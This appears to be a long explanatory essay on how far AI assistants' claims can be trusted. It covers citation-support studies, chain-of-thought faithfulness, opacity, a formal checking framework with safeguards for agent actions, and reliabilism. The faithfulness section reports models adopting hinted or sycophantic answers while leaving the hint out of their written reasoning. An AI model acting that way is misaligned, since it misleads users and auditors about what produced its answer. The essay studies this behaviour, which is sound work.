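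*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists read the sources themselves, rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

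The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't support it. In another case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

The 31% figure is for whole answers, and it includes answers with no sources as well as answers whose sources don't support them. It does not measure how often an individual claim lacks support. Two later studies counted claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, and got very different rates.

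For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model broke these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the overview cited. It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported: the pages did not address 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the pages it cited described a flyby. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. Xu and colleagues also found that whether a claim was supported was largely independent of the quality of the sources, so choosing better pages would not by itself prevent unsupported claims.

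Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. After correcting for errors by their automatic checker, they estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could score (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview, for a parent whose child had bumped their head, included the instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

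Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Most of the trending searches were about sports and entertainment, while the health questions were long and often complicated. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page that the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues tested statements against the citations attached to them. A claim could pass the first check and fail the second if the overview cited the right page in the wrong place. The tenant's question about her appeal is more like the health questions than a search for a sports result, so the lower rate of support is probably the better guide for her.

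Support can also be poor for claims made by deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of cited pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed a check against the cited page. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the pass rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

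Their method probably makes the results look worse than they are. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to support. The language model that graded the claims also failed any it was uncertain about. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes another benchmark, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. These rates depend so heavily on the questions and the grading that none of them can replace checking the cited page.

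Even a page that supports the answer may not have influenced it. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relation between citation support and the scores for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The model may have answered mainly from its weights, or it may have written the answer first and then searched for matching pages.

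The scores do not show whether the retrieved documents affected the answers. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and a page can support every sentence of an incomplete answer. Agnoli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would need to compare the model's answers with and without retrieval to find out.

### Whether written reasoning reports what produced the answer

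Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the assistant writes that the section sets a 30-day period, that the ruling arrived on 3 March and that the last day is therefore 2 April, an auditor can check each step. But checking the steps doesn't show whether they produced the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it did produce the answer.

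*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithful reasoning as a path P → C → A, from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, a shortcut P → A bypasses the chain of thought. The paper proposes three tests:

- Sufficiency: knowing C reduces uncertainty about A.
- Completeness: C captures all the information in P that matters to A.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

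Suppose the tenant adds that her neighbour thinks the period is 30 days. The assistant adopts his figure and then writes a derivation from the statute without mentioning him. The derivation might pass the sufficiency test, since a reader would predict "30 days" from it. It fails the completeness test because it leaves out the neighbour, and it fails the necessity test if the assistant would have given the same answer after a different derivation.

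Experiments with hints imitate this situation. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that in earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights are public, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which, like the neighbour's remark, invite the model to agree with a suggested answer.

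Young counted keywords and found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A tenant who sees only the final answer will therefore usually miss a hint's influence, even when an auditor who can read the full reasoning could find it.

These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Hint experiments also examine only one known influence at a time. A model that mentions the hint may leave out something else that affected its answer.

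Other experiments cut the reasoning short or insert an error into it to see whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews such work and notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. Models also often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises several studies and describes models trained to reason as more faithful than other models but "far from perfect". An auditor therefore has more reason to trust a long calculation that the model could not do without writing it out than three paragraphs explaining a deadline it could recall.

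A system's written reasoning can also be less accurate than the process that produced its answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes "silent error corrections", in which a model corrects a mistake internally but leaves it in the written reasoning. An auditor who finds the mistake might wrongly conclude that the answer depends on it.

Unfaithful reasoning can still support an answer well. If the derivation from the statute is sound, the tenant's adviser can check it and rely on the result, even if the assistant actually copied the neighbour's figure. The danger is that the adviser may then think the assistant works from statutes, when it will repeat whatever figure the next tenant's neighbour suggests.

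### Grounds that nobody can inspect

An auditor can examine documents, tool logs and written derivations, but much of what produces an answer remains hidden. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process opaque to a person if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Kubyshkina and Petrolo, in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, divide these elements into inputs, procedure and output, and call an algorithm opaque to someone if she lacks a justification for at least one of them.

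Their example is a face-recognition program. Its inputs are opaque to a user who does not know which images its developers trained it on. Its procedure is opaque if she does not understand what its internal layers compute. Its output is opaque if it conflicts with what she already believes, for instance if the program reports two different people where she knows there is only one. In their logic, i, p and o stand for the input, procedure and output, and an algorithm is opaque when

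¬Ki ∨ ¬□p ∨ ¬Bo,

meaning that the agent does not know the input data, has no evidence for the procedure, or does not believe the output. Knowing the data here means being aware of them, so an agent can know data that are incorrect.

Opacity of inputs and opacity of procedure need different remedies. The service could publish a list of the assistant's sources without making its computation any easier to follow. Opacity of output is a less natural category. A tenant who disbelieves a correct deadline has a conflict to resolve, but nothing about the answer is hidden from her. If she believes the deadline merely because it suits her, she satisfies the condition Bo without having any justification for the output.

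Internalists hold that only the thinker's own perspective counts, so they can deny that hidden grounds justify anything. If nobody can reach the information in the weights, it gives nobody a reason to accept "30 days", however well it explains the answer. Internalists who include a thinker's whole mental life could also count information in a model's weights, but only if they held that the model has a mental life.

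Externalists can reply that this standard would rule out much of what people know. Someone may know that Lincoln was tall long after she has forgotten every book and photograph she learned it from, and she cannot inspect the process in her brain that preserved the fact. On this view, a reliable process can justify its answers even if it is hidden, and opacity only makes it harder for others to tell that it does. Computational reliabilism develops this reply for computer methods. An internalist may answer that she at least seems to remember this, and that the apparent memory is part of her perspective. It is not clear that a language model has anything equivalent.

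The survey by Fierro and colleagues does not favour either side. Their condition for justified true belief requires the model to be partly interpretable, which suits the internalist, and they classify the virtue definition as externalist. Both definitions were popular. They add that the two may coincide in practice, because researchers would use much the same tools to look for intellectual virtue as for a justification.

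An auditor can do her work without deciding whether a hidden process can justify an answer, provided she records "no inspectable grounds" rather than "no grounds". The externalist may be right that the process justifies the answer, but the auditor's evidence for this would be the assistant's track record over many answers. She cannot tell from that record whether this particular "30 days" came from the act in force or from the one it replaced. To find support for this answer, she would have to check it against the statute.

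## Checking a claim against sources and accepted facts

An auditor checking "30 days" against the statute has to make more than one comparison, because the document that the assistant used may not support the answer, or may support it but conflict with what tenancy lawyers now accept as the law. Alglave and Cousot's semantics separates these comparisons. It defines when a claim passes all of them, classifies the ways it can fail, and sets further conditions that a system must meet before acting on the claim.

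### Three knowledge bases and four statuses

A knowledge base here consists of facts and rules, and each rule has premises and a conclusion. The knowledge base justifies a claim if the claim is one of the facts or follows from them by repeated use of the rules. Justification logic has a term for each reason, whereas this framework records only whether some derivation exists. An application has three knowledge bases:

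- K_U, the accepted domain knowledge, contains the facts and rules that the application treats as correct. For the tenants' advice service, this might be a table of appeal periods that a lawyer keeps up to date, with rules for counting days.
- K_S, the source-derived knowledge, contains whatever follows from the facts that the application has extracted from its sources, such as the official database and the tenant's delivery record.
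- K_E, the effective knowledge, contains what the system can use at the moment. The application builds it from the messages in the current context, which may include mistaken summaries and outdated results.

Each knowledge base gives a claim c one of four statuses, depending on whether it justifies c, its negation ¬c, both or neither:

| Status | Justifies c? | Justifies ¬c? | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
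| + | yes | no | justified only |
| − | no | yes | refuted only |
| ± | yes | yes | both |
| ? | no | no | neither |

We write K ⊢⁺ c when c has the status + in K.

This four-way division comes from work by the logicians Michael Dunn and Nuel Belnap in the 1970s. It suits an application whose documents disagree. Suppose the database lists an appeal period of 30 days, a court notice lists 14, and a rule allows only one appeal period per ruling. Then "30 days" has the status ± in K_S. A Fitting model could represent this conflict only at a dead-end world where the agent believes everything. Here, nothing else follows from the conflict unless a rule permits it.

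Xu and colleagues' categories of unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews fit the same scheme if we treat the cited pages as the knowledge base. A claim is marked ? if the pages do not address it, − if they contradict it and ± if they conflict with one another about it. *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) applies the division to a language model by testing separately whether the model can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. The result describes which claims the model would affirm, so it is closer to K_E than to K_U.

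A claim's status in a knowledge base does not settle what the system should tell the user. *Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a separate output status, Undetermined, for cases where no certificate licenses either asserting or denying a claim.

### From a message to a claim that passes

The check starts from a message, m. In the passport app, a message is a record with explicit fields for its type, the action, the draft it concerns and the result. The app compares these fields with a table that the developers wrote. If exactly one row matches, m denotes the source item in that row, which we call s. If several rows match, the app records a failure instead of choosing one.

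The source item s determines the message's candidate claims, and the assertion relation determines which of them are asserted. The developers specify which items support which claims in a relation called SourceSupport. An asserted claim c counts as supported if s has the status + in K_S, s supports c, and c has the status + in K_U.

The message itself must also have the status + in K_E. Leaving out the time indices, the full definition is:

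ReliableClaim(m, c) = Asserts(m, c) ∧ K_E ⊢⁺ m ∧ K_S ⊢⁺ s ∧ SourceSupport(s, c) ∧ K_U ⊢⁺ c

In the tenant's case, m is the message "30 days", s is the text of the section in the official database, and c is the claim that she has 30 calendar days from the day the ruling reached her. ReliableClaim holds if all of these are true:

1. The assistant uses m to assert c.
2. Its effective knowledge justifies m and does not refute it.
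3. Its sources justify s and do not refute it.
4. The section supports c.
5. The lawyer's table gives the same period, with no entry against it.

The same item s has to meet conditions 3 and 4, which avoids the problem in Russell's example of the Prime Minister's name. An auditor who applies ReliableClaim cannot pass an answer by combining the bad source the message denotes with a good one elsewhere in the database.

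However, the link between m and s is a row in a table and does not record how the model produced m. An assistant that recalls "30 days" from its training can pass if its message maps to a well-supported item. ReliableClaim therefore tests whether the claim has grounds, but not whether the system used them.

The context, the sources and the accepted knowledge can all change, so a claim that meets the definition now may not meet it later. The application has to check the claim against the definition again each time it relies on the claim.

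### Diagnosing a failure

When an asserted claim fails, the statuses show where. The examples in the table assume that the assistant has asserted "30 days".

| m in K_E | c in K_U | s in K_S | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, ± or ? | any | any | Effective failure | The context contains "30 days" and a message denying it |
| + | − | any | Refuted assertion | The lawyer's table gives 14 days |
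| + | ? | any | Unsupported assertion | The table has no entry for this tribunal |
| + | ± | + | Mismatch between source and accepted knowledge | The table has conflicting entries, while the database gives 30 days |
| + | ± | − | Refuted source, contradictory claim | The table has conflicting entries, and the sources refute the cited item |
| + | ± | ± or ? | Unsettled source | The table has conflicting entries, and the sources do not settle the matter |
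| + | + | −, ± or ? | Source status failure | The table gives 30 days, but the assistant cites a section that its sources list as superseded |
| + | + | +, but s does not support c | Source support gap | The table gives 30 days, but the assistant cites a valid section about fees |
| + | + | +, and s supports c | None: ReliableClaim holds | The table gives 30 days, and the cited section sets that period |

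Every asserted claim falls into exactly one row, because m, c and s each have exactly one status. The diagnosis also suggests who should act. The lawyer has to resolve conflicting entries in the table, while a source support gap needs a better citation.

What people call hallucination can fall into more than one row. Alglave and Cousot give invented citations as an example of unsupported assertion. But if the assistant invents a citation for a period that matches the lawyer's table, this is a source status failure, because the claim is correct and only the source is missing.

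The table describes the present state of the claim. To find out how a failure arose, an auditor needs the trace, which is the application's log of events. The framework defines several diagnoses that depend on it, including these two:

- A **stale source** once supported the claim, at a time when K_U also justified it. K_S still gives the source item the status +, but K_U no longer gives the claim that status. This happens if parliament cuts the period to 14 days and the lawyer updates the table, but nobody updates the service's copy of the statute. The current diagnosis is a refuted assertion, and the trace adds that the assistant's source used to be right.
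- An **added hypothesis** is a premise that the system used without being able to rely on it, and without which the claim does not follow. The passport app might silently assume that Oma's old passport is still valid. The tenant's assistant might assume that the ruling reached her on the day the tribunal issued it.

An auditor can tell that a system added a hypothesis only from a record of the premises it actually used. Finding a premise that would fill the gap doesn't show that the system used it. For a language model, this record may be hard to get because the model's written reasoning can leave out what produced the answer.

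### The passport example

Alglave and Cousot work through one small case in full. Oma's current draft is d₀, and d₁is the draft that will exist after she edits the form. By the same rule, each draft is ready for submission if the picture meets the requirements, the form is complete and Oma has confirmed the draft.

| | d₀ is ready | d₁ is ready, asserted before the edit | d₁ is ready, asserted after the edit |
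|---|---|---|---|
| Status in K_E, K_S, K_U | (+, +, +) | (+, ?, ?) | (+, ?, ?) |
| Evidence cited | current checks of d₀ | none, and none required for a mere proposal | old checks of d₀ |
| Verdict | accept | reject as an unsupported assertion | reject because the form check is stale |

At the start, messages in the context record that draft d₀ passed the picture check, that its form is complete and that Oma has confirmed it. Each knowledge base can derive from its own version of these facts that d₀ is ready, and the source item for readiness supports the claim. The app accepts the claim and marks the draft as ready.

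In a variation, a toy neural network proposes the message. From the same context, it can return either "d₀ is ready" or "d₁ is ready". The app accepts the message about d₀. The message about d₁ also has the status + in K_E, so the system could use it, but nobody has checked d₁, and neither the sources nor the accepted knowledge settles whether it is ready. This lack of support is the only reason to reject the message. Approving the network as a whole, or its context, would not have distinguished the two messages.

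Suppose Oma edits the form after the app has marked d₀ as ready. One service logs the edit, and the app obtains a new picture record for d₁. The app proposes to mark d₁ as ready but cites the old checks. The app has to reject this proposal because the form check is no longer valid evidence after the edit.

The form check is now stale, although it is still true of d₀. The app needs a new picture check, form check and confirmation before it can mark d₁ as ready.

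### Acting on a claim

An app that fills in forms does more than assert claims. It also changes things, and a claim can pass ReliableClaim when an action based on it would still be wrong. Before the app takes an action, a component called a safeguard runs five checks:

- **Validity.** Every claim that the action's message asserts passes ReliableClaim.
- **Required claims.** Every claim that the specification requires at this point passes ReliableClaim through some message.
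- **Current witnesses.** Every claim that needs a witness has one in the trace, and no later event has invalidated it.
- **Authority.** Every authorising event that the specification requires, such as Oma's confirmation, is on record.
- **Permitted effect.** The action makes exactly the change it records, and the specification allows that change.

To see why the last check matters, suppose Oma edits the form just before the app marks d₀ as ready, and the trace doesn't record the edit. The claim that d₀ is ready still has the statuses (+, +, +). The old checks look current because the trace contains no event that invalidates them, and it also contains Oma's confirmation of d₀. Only the permitted-effect check fails, because her current draft is now d₁ and the specification allows the app to mark only the current draft.

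The authority check tests only whether the authorising event is on record, so it is weaker than its name suggests. If Oma withdrew her confirmation, the original event would still be in the trace, so the check would still pass. The passport app therefore also requires the confirmation as a current witness, which a withdrawal invalidates. The specification should define who may authorise what, and authority logics can be used to state this.

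Alglave and Cousot prove that the app never takes an action its policy forbids if the safeguard applies the checks correctly, the trace records each step accurately, and every action that passes the checks is one the policy allows. The proof does not cover Oma's own edits, which the safeguard cannot prevent.

### Worlds that look alike

In theory, the safeguard takes the current state of the world as an input. A real one has only the observations that the app's services give it. In the case of the unlogged edit, two worlds are possible:

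| World | Current draft | Readiness service reports | Edit observer reports | Should the app mark d₀ as ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | d₀ | nothing | nothing | yes |
| w₁ | d₁ | nothing | an edit | no |

A guard that receives only the readiness service's reports gets the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Alglave and Cousot prove more generally that a guard can accept every acceptable action and reject every unacceptable one if and only if worlds that produce the same observations always require the same decision.

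If they don't, the app can still use a cautious guard, which accepts an action only if it is acceptable in every world that fits the observations. Among the guards that never accept a bad action, this one accepts the most good ones. With only the readiness service, it does not mark d₀ as ready, even in w₀. Adding the edit observer's reports lets it decide correctly in both worlds. More reasoning over the old trace could not have achieved this, because the trace did not contain the edit.

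The same limit applies to the tenant's assistant. While the official database lags behind a change in the law, a checker that uses only the database gets the same input as if the law had not changed. A feed of newly passed acts might help, but a better model would not.

The cautious guard also can't always explain its refusals. In w₀ the action fails none of the five checks, so if the guard refused it there and reported a forbidden effect, the report would be false. The guard can give a reason only if that reason holds in every world that fits the observations. Otherwise, it can refuse the action but can't truthfully report that the action failed a check.

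Developers might want to know the smallest number of services that would give the guard enough information. Even deciding whether some set of k services is enough is NP-complete, as hard as set cover, the problem of covering a set with as few given subsets as possible. Each service distinguishes certain pairs of worlds, and the chosen services must together distinguish every pair that calls for different decisions.

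A program also cannot always confirm the status +, which requires that c has a derivation and ¬c has none. A program can confirm that a derivation exists by finding one, but if the knowledge base is infinite, no program can in general confirm that none exists. Finite knowledge bases avoid this problem.

### Merging distinct claims

Applications also lose information when they store it. Once the passport app has stored the clear scan and the blurred scan as the same thumbnail, it cannot distinguish claims about one from claims about the other. Alglave and Cousot treat this as merging, in which the app puts several claims into one class and applies its rules to the class instead of to each claim.

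Merging never loses a conclusion, but it can add unfounded ones. Suppose one of the app's rules is that if the clear scan has arrived, the passport number is readable. Once the app merges the arrival of the clear scan with that of the blurred one, the rule becomes "if a scan has arrived, the passport number is readable". The app will then conclude that the number is readable even if only the blurred scan has arrived.

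It adds none if the rules are stable. Rules are stable if, when we replace a rule's premises with any claims merged with them, the original rules still lead to the rule's conclusion or to a claim merged with it. The scan rule is not stable, because the arrival of the blurred scan leads to neither. A program can test whether a finite set of rules is stable. A safe first merge does not make a second one safe, so a system that compresses its records twice has to be careful at both steps.

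Merging can also create contradictions, even if the knowledge base has no rules. Suppose it contains the facts that the clear scan is readable and that the blurred scan is not. Each claim has a definite status before merging. If the app merges "the clear scan is readable" and "the blurred scan is readable" into "the scan is readable", and merges their negations likewise, the merged claim has the status ±, because one fact supports it and the other supports its negation. An auditor would find no conflict between the sources themselves.

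The status of a merged claim therefore gives only limited information about the original claims. If the merged claim has the status ?, so does every claim in the class. If it has + and the rules are stable, at least one claim in the class has +, but we can't tell which from the merged claim's status. In the passport example, the developers supply the missing information by specifying that the thumbnail supports only the claim about the clear scan.

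Whether merging two claims does harm depends on which claims the application has to get right. Suppose the tenants' service stores "the ruling came by post" and "the ruling came by hand" as one claim, "the ruling was delivered". The merge is harmless if the service only needs to get the appeal deadline right and the rules count days the same way for both kinds of delivery. If a rule adds a day for post that arrives at a weekend, the merge is unsafe, but the service can give the wrong deadline because of it only when a ruling came at a weekend.

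Alglave and Cousot define when two claims are interchangeable. Let Q be the set of claims whose statuses the application must preserve, together with their negations. Two claims x and y are interchangeable if, for every set H of other claims, adding x to H leads to the same claims in Q as adding y. The application may merge x and y if they are interchangeable, their negations are also interchangeable, and the developers permit the merge.

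Making all the merges that meet this condition gives the coarsest safe merging. It preserves the four statuses of every claim in Q, and any other permitted merging that does so and treats negations consistently makes only some of the same merges. One direction holds because, after a merge, the application has the same input whether x or y was true. If some H calls for different answers in the two cases, the application must get one of them wrong.

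How hard it is to find this merging depends on the rules. If every rule has at most one premise, other facts don't affect what follows from x or y. A program can then compare the consequences of x alone with those of y alone in polynomial time.

With two premises per rule, x and y may behave alike on their own and differ only in combination with other facts, as in the weekend example. One such combination is enough to prove a merge unsafe, but proving it safe may mean ruling out every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts. Deciding whether even one proposed merge is safe is coNP-complete for such rules, so no algorithm can decide all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP. This remains true if the rules contain no cycles and the application has to preserve only a single claim and its negation.

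The proof encodes a logical formula as a set of rules. A chain of rules leads from x to the target claim only if H gives every variable in the formula a truth value. If H makes a variable both true and false, or makes part of the formula false, other rules lead to the target with or without x. So x makes a difference that y doesn't if and only if H satisfies the formula, and the merge is safe if and only if no assignment satisfies it.

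Rules with several premises are common. The passport app's readiness rule, for example, has three. But the result concerns the worst case, and developers of a small application could try every combination. Alglave and Cousot's software does not compute safe mergings and works with whatever representation the developers supply.

### Accepted knowledge and truth

ReliableClaim uses accepted domain knowledge in place of truth. Suppose again that the legislature cut the period to 14 days yesterday. If the lawyer has already changed the table, "30 days" has the statuses (+, +, −) and fails as a refuted assertion. If she hasn't, the statuses are (+, +, +), and the assistant asserts a false claim that passes every condition. The framework misses errors that the knowledge bases share because it only detects disagreement between them.

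K_S and K_U are also less independent than they look. The application extracts the facts in K_S from its sources, but it takes the rules in K_S from K_U, leaving out some rules and merging some claims. If the lawyer's rules wrongly count the period from the date of the ruling instead of the date of delivery, K_S and K_U will both give the wrong last day. Comparing them therefore tests the facts better than it tests the rules.

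The framework is less useful for simple questions, since a tenant whose service had a complete and correct table of deadlines could consult the table and ignore the assistant. It is more useful where the accepted knowledge consists of general rules that the application must apply to one person's papers, as the passport app does. Any checking procedure also needs some stand-in for truth, because people can compare an answer with the facts only through further evidence. An explicit K_U at least shows whose facts and rules the verdict depends on.

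Alglave and Cousot acknowledge that in many fields meanings are unclear, disputed or changing, so K_U is not fully available. For such cases they allow an application to use two knowledge bases as bounds. The smaller, K_lo, contains only what the application can be sure belongs to K_U, and the larger, K_hi, contains everything that might belong. A claim passes the bounded test if K_lo justifies it and K_hi does not justify its negation.

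Suppose lawyers disagree about whether the act that cuts the period to 14 days is already in force. The service can put the act in K_hi and leave it out of K_lo. K_hi justifies the negation of "30 days", so the claim does not pass, and the service withholds the answer without taking a side. This protects the tenant when the lawyers know about the dispute, but not if the truth lies outside both bounds.

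Besides K_U, the developers have to specify what each message means, which claims it asserts, which sources support which claims, and what the system may do. A mistake in any of these can let a bad claim pass the check. For example, the assistant that takes the 30-day period from the superseded section has no information about the new act, which kept the period the same. The section has the status + in K_S, and the claim has the status + in K_U. If SourceSupport still links the two, ReliableClaim holds, although the assistant is right only by luck. SourceSupport can change over time, so the developers could have removed the link when the new act came into force, but only if they knew about the act.

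The guarantee about actions also depends on the policy. In the passport example, the developers made current witnesses the policy's only requirement, and one of the five checks already covers that, so the policy allows every readiness update that passes all five. This shows that the conditions are consistent, but a real passport office would have its own rules, and someone would have to show that the checks cover them.

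Alglave and Cousot have written a software library that applies the checks. They verified encodings of their theorems in the proof checker Lean, except for the results on how hard safe merging is, which they proved on paper. They tested the library on three valid and five invalid proposals they had constructed. The full set of checks admitted all the valid proposals and rejected all the invalid ones. Checking only the pattern of events let one invalid proposal through, and checking only permissions and accurate recording let four through.

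These cases do not show that each of the five checks is necessary. When the researchers removed the checks one at a time, the other four still caught every invalid proposal. The tests did not use a live model, so they also do not measure how often the checks would block good answers or how often a claim that passes them would be false.

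## Judging how often such claims are true

A tenant who cannot examine the basis for the assistant's answers may still be able to find out how often they are right. Suppose a lawyer at the tenants' advice service checks 1,000 of the assistant's past answers about deadlines against the law in force at the time and finds 960 correct. Philosophers disagree about what this record shows about the next answer. The success rate depends on which past answers the lawyer counts.

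### Process reliabilism

Process reliabilism judges whether a belief is justified by how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. In Goldman's version, seeing in good light is such a process and wishful thinking is not. The believer need not know how the process works, or even that it is reliable.

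Goldman requires only conditional reliability of processes that start from other beliefs, because even a sound calculation gives a wrong result from a wrong figure. A process is conditionally reliable if it tends to produce true conclusions from true premises. The assistant's date calculator meets this standard even if the assistant enters the wrong delivery date.

He also allows for defeat, which means that a belief loses its justification if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. If an assistant retrieves a superseded statute together with a notice naming the new act, reading the notice is such a process.

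Reliabilism suits AI systems because it does not require them to understand anything. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take the view that a system's outputs can be justified even if it has no grasp of truth, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. People can also investigate whether a system is reliable. sotto voce's *Reliabilism Applied*, a blog post about a model that diagnoses a bug in a program, points out that researchers could run the model on a thousand such bugs and count the correct diagnoses.

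However, the belief is the tenant's, and her own habits are part of the process that produces it. If she forgets to mention when she received the ruling, she will get worse answers than a tenant who gives the date. The same post leaves open whether the user is part of the process or part of the conditions under which it runs. The lawyer does not need to settle this, since on either view she should count answers to vague questions separately from answers to full ones.

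Reliabilists do not say exactly how often a process must produce true beliefs. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer can set a threshold by weighing the effort of checking it against the harm of being wrong.

### How accurate is accurate enough

Suppose that looking up the deadline takes 1 unit of the tenant's time and money, that the check never fails, and that she loses 50 units if she misses the deadline. If the assistant's answers are right with probability p, she loses 50 × (1 − p) units on average by relying on one without checking. This is less than the 1 unit she would spend on checking only if p is greater than 0.98.

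In general, if a check costs c and an error costs L, relying unchecked is better when

p > 1 − c/L.

If a missed deadline cost only 20, the threshold would be 95%, and the assistant's overall accuracy of 96% would be high enough. At a cost of 50, 96% is too low, so the tenant should check.

But suppose the lawyer now sorts the 1,000 answers by how recently parliament changed the statute. The assistant was right 890 times out of 900 on settled statutes and 70 times out of 100 on recently amended ones. She then notices that the assistant often miscounts when a ruling arrives by post at a weekend, so she splits the answers on settled statutes again by whether the ruling arrived that way.

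| Answers counted | Right | Accuracy | Average cost of relying unchecked | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deadlines | 960 of 1,000 | 96.0% | 2.00 | check |
| Recently amended statutes | 70 of 100 | 70.0% | 15.00 | check |
| Settled statutes | 890 of 900 | 98.9% | 0.56 | rely |
| Settled statutes, weekend post | 52 of 60 | 86.7% | 6.67 | check |
| Settled statutes, other delivery | 838 of 840 | 99.8% | 0.12 | rely |

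A tenant whose case falls under a settled statute and whose ruling came by post on a Saturday belongs to three of these classes. Each class has a correct success rate, but the lawyer's advice would depend on which one she used. She would tell the tenant to check the AI's answer if she used the rate for all deadlines or for settled statutes with weekend post, and to rely on it if she used the rate for all settled statutes.

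### The generality problem

People can describe the process behind any belief more or less broadly, and each description picks out a different reference class. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. For the bug diagnosis, sotto voce lists descriptions ranging from "AI inference" to this model's debugging of Python to its work on this type of error, with this code and this prompt.

Reliabilists need a class somewhere between the two ends of such a list. The broadest class includes poems and film recommendations, so its success rate is almost useless for judging claims about appeal periods. The narrowest contains only the tenant's own answer, so its success rate is 100% if the answer is true and 0% if it is false. Every true belief would then be justified, including lucky guesses. Reliabilists have not agreed on how to choose a class in between. A general verdict such as Hila's,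 that language models nearly meet the reliabilist standard, leaves open which of their uses meet it.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that it makes no sense to give a single percentage of true outputs for chatbots. We can't infer one chatbot's rate from another's. In the broadcasters' study of news answers, for example, Gemini had sourcing problems three times as often as the next worst assistant, so the overall rate described none of the four. Magnus adds that engineers keep adjusting each system, so an answer that drew public ridicule may disappear because the whole system improved or because someone patched that one answer. The rate also varies with the topic and with small differences in wording.

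Magnus therefore asks what a reader can do when faced with a chatbot's claim, rather than treating the matter as purely empirical. His objection rules out a single rate of true claims for all chatbots, but the lawyer can still measure how often one version of one assistant is right on the questions that tenants ask. She would have to repeat the count after each update.

She also needs enough cases. To be 95% confident that accuracy in some class is above 98%, she needs at least 149 answers, all correct, because an assistant with exactly 98% accuracy would get 149 in a row right about 5% of the time. A class such as "weekend post, this tribunal, since the last update" might contain only a dozen answers. Even the 900 answers on settled statutes are borderline, because the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 98.0% to 99.4%, with its lower end just under the threshold.

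Somebody must also be able to recognise the class before knowing whether the answer is right. Few tenants know when parliament last amended a section, but the service could look this up and attach a warning. Over 1,000 questions, checking everything costs 1,000 and checking nothing costs 2,000. Checking only the answers on amended statutes costs 600, made up of 100 for the checks and 500 for the ten remaining errors. This saves 400 compared with checking everything, so telling the two kinds of statute apart is worth up to 0.4 per question to the service.

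These considerations limit the choice of class but do not explain why the age of a statute is a better basis for sorting than, say, the first letter of the tenant's surname. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, offers an explanation in terms of the routes by which facts can affect an answer. Reynolds looks at a whole arrangement, meaning a model together with the records, tools and reviewers available for a task, and distinguishes two ways in which its output can be answerable to the facts:

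- **Derivative answerability** comes from the past. People corrected the texts that the model learned from, and training preserved some of the effects of those corrections.
- **Live answerability** requires a current route, such as a database search or a failed test, by which a new discrepancy can affect what the arrangement produces now.

An assistant that answers only from its training can do well on settled statutes, because lawyers wrote about them correctly for years, but its answers cannot reflect a change in the law after training. Reynolds makes the same point about a sentence reporting that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. The same conditions would make the sentence true whether it came from a calibrated assay or from a model that produces such numbers because they fit the genre. But calibration logs and later checks could reveal an error only in the assay's figure.

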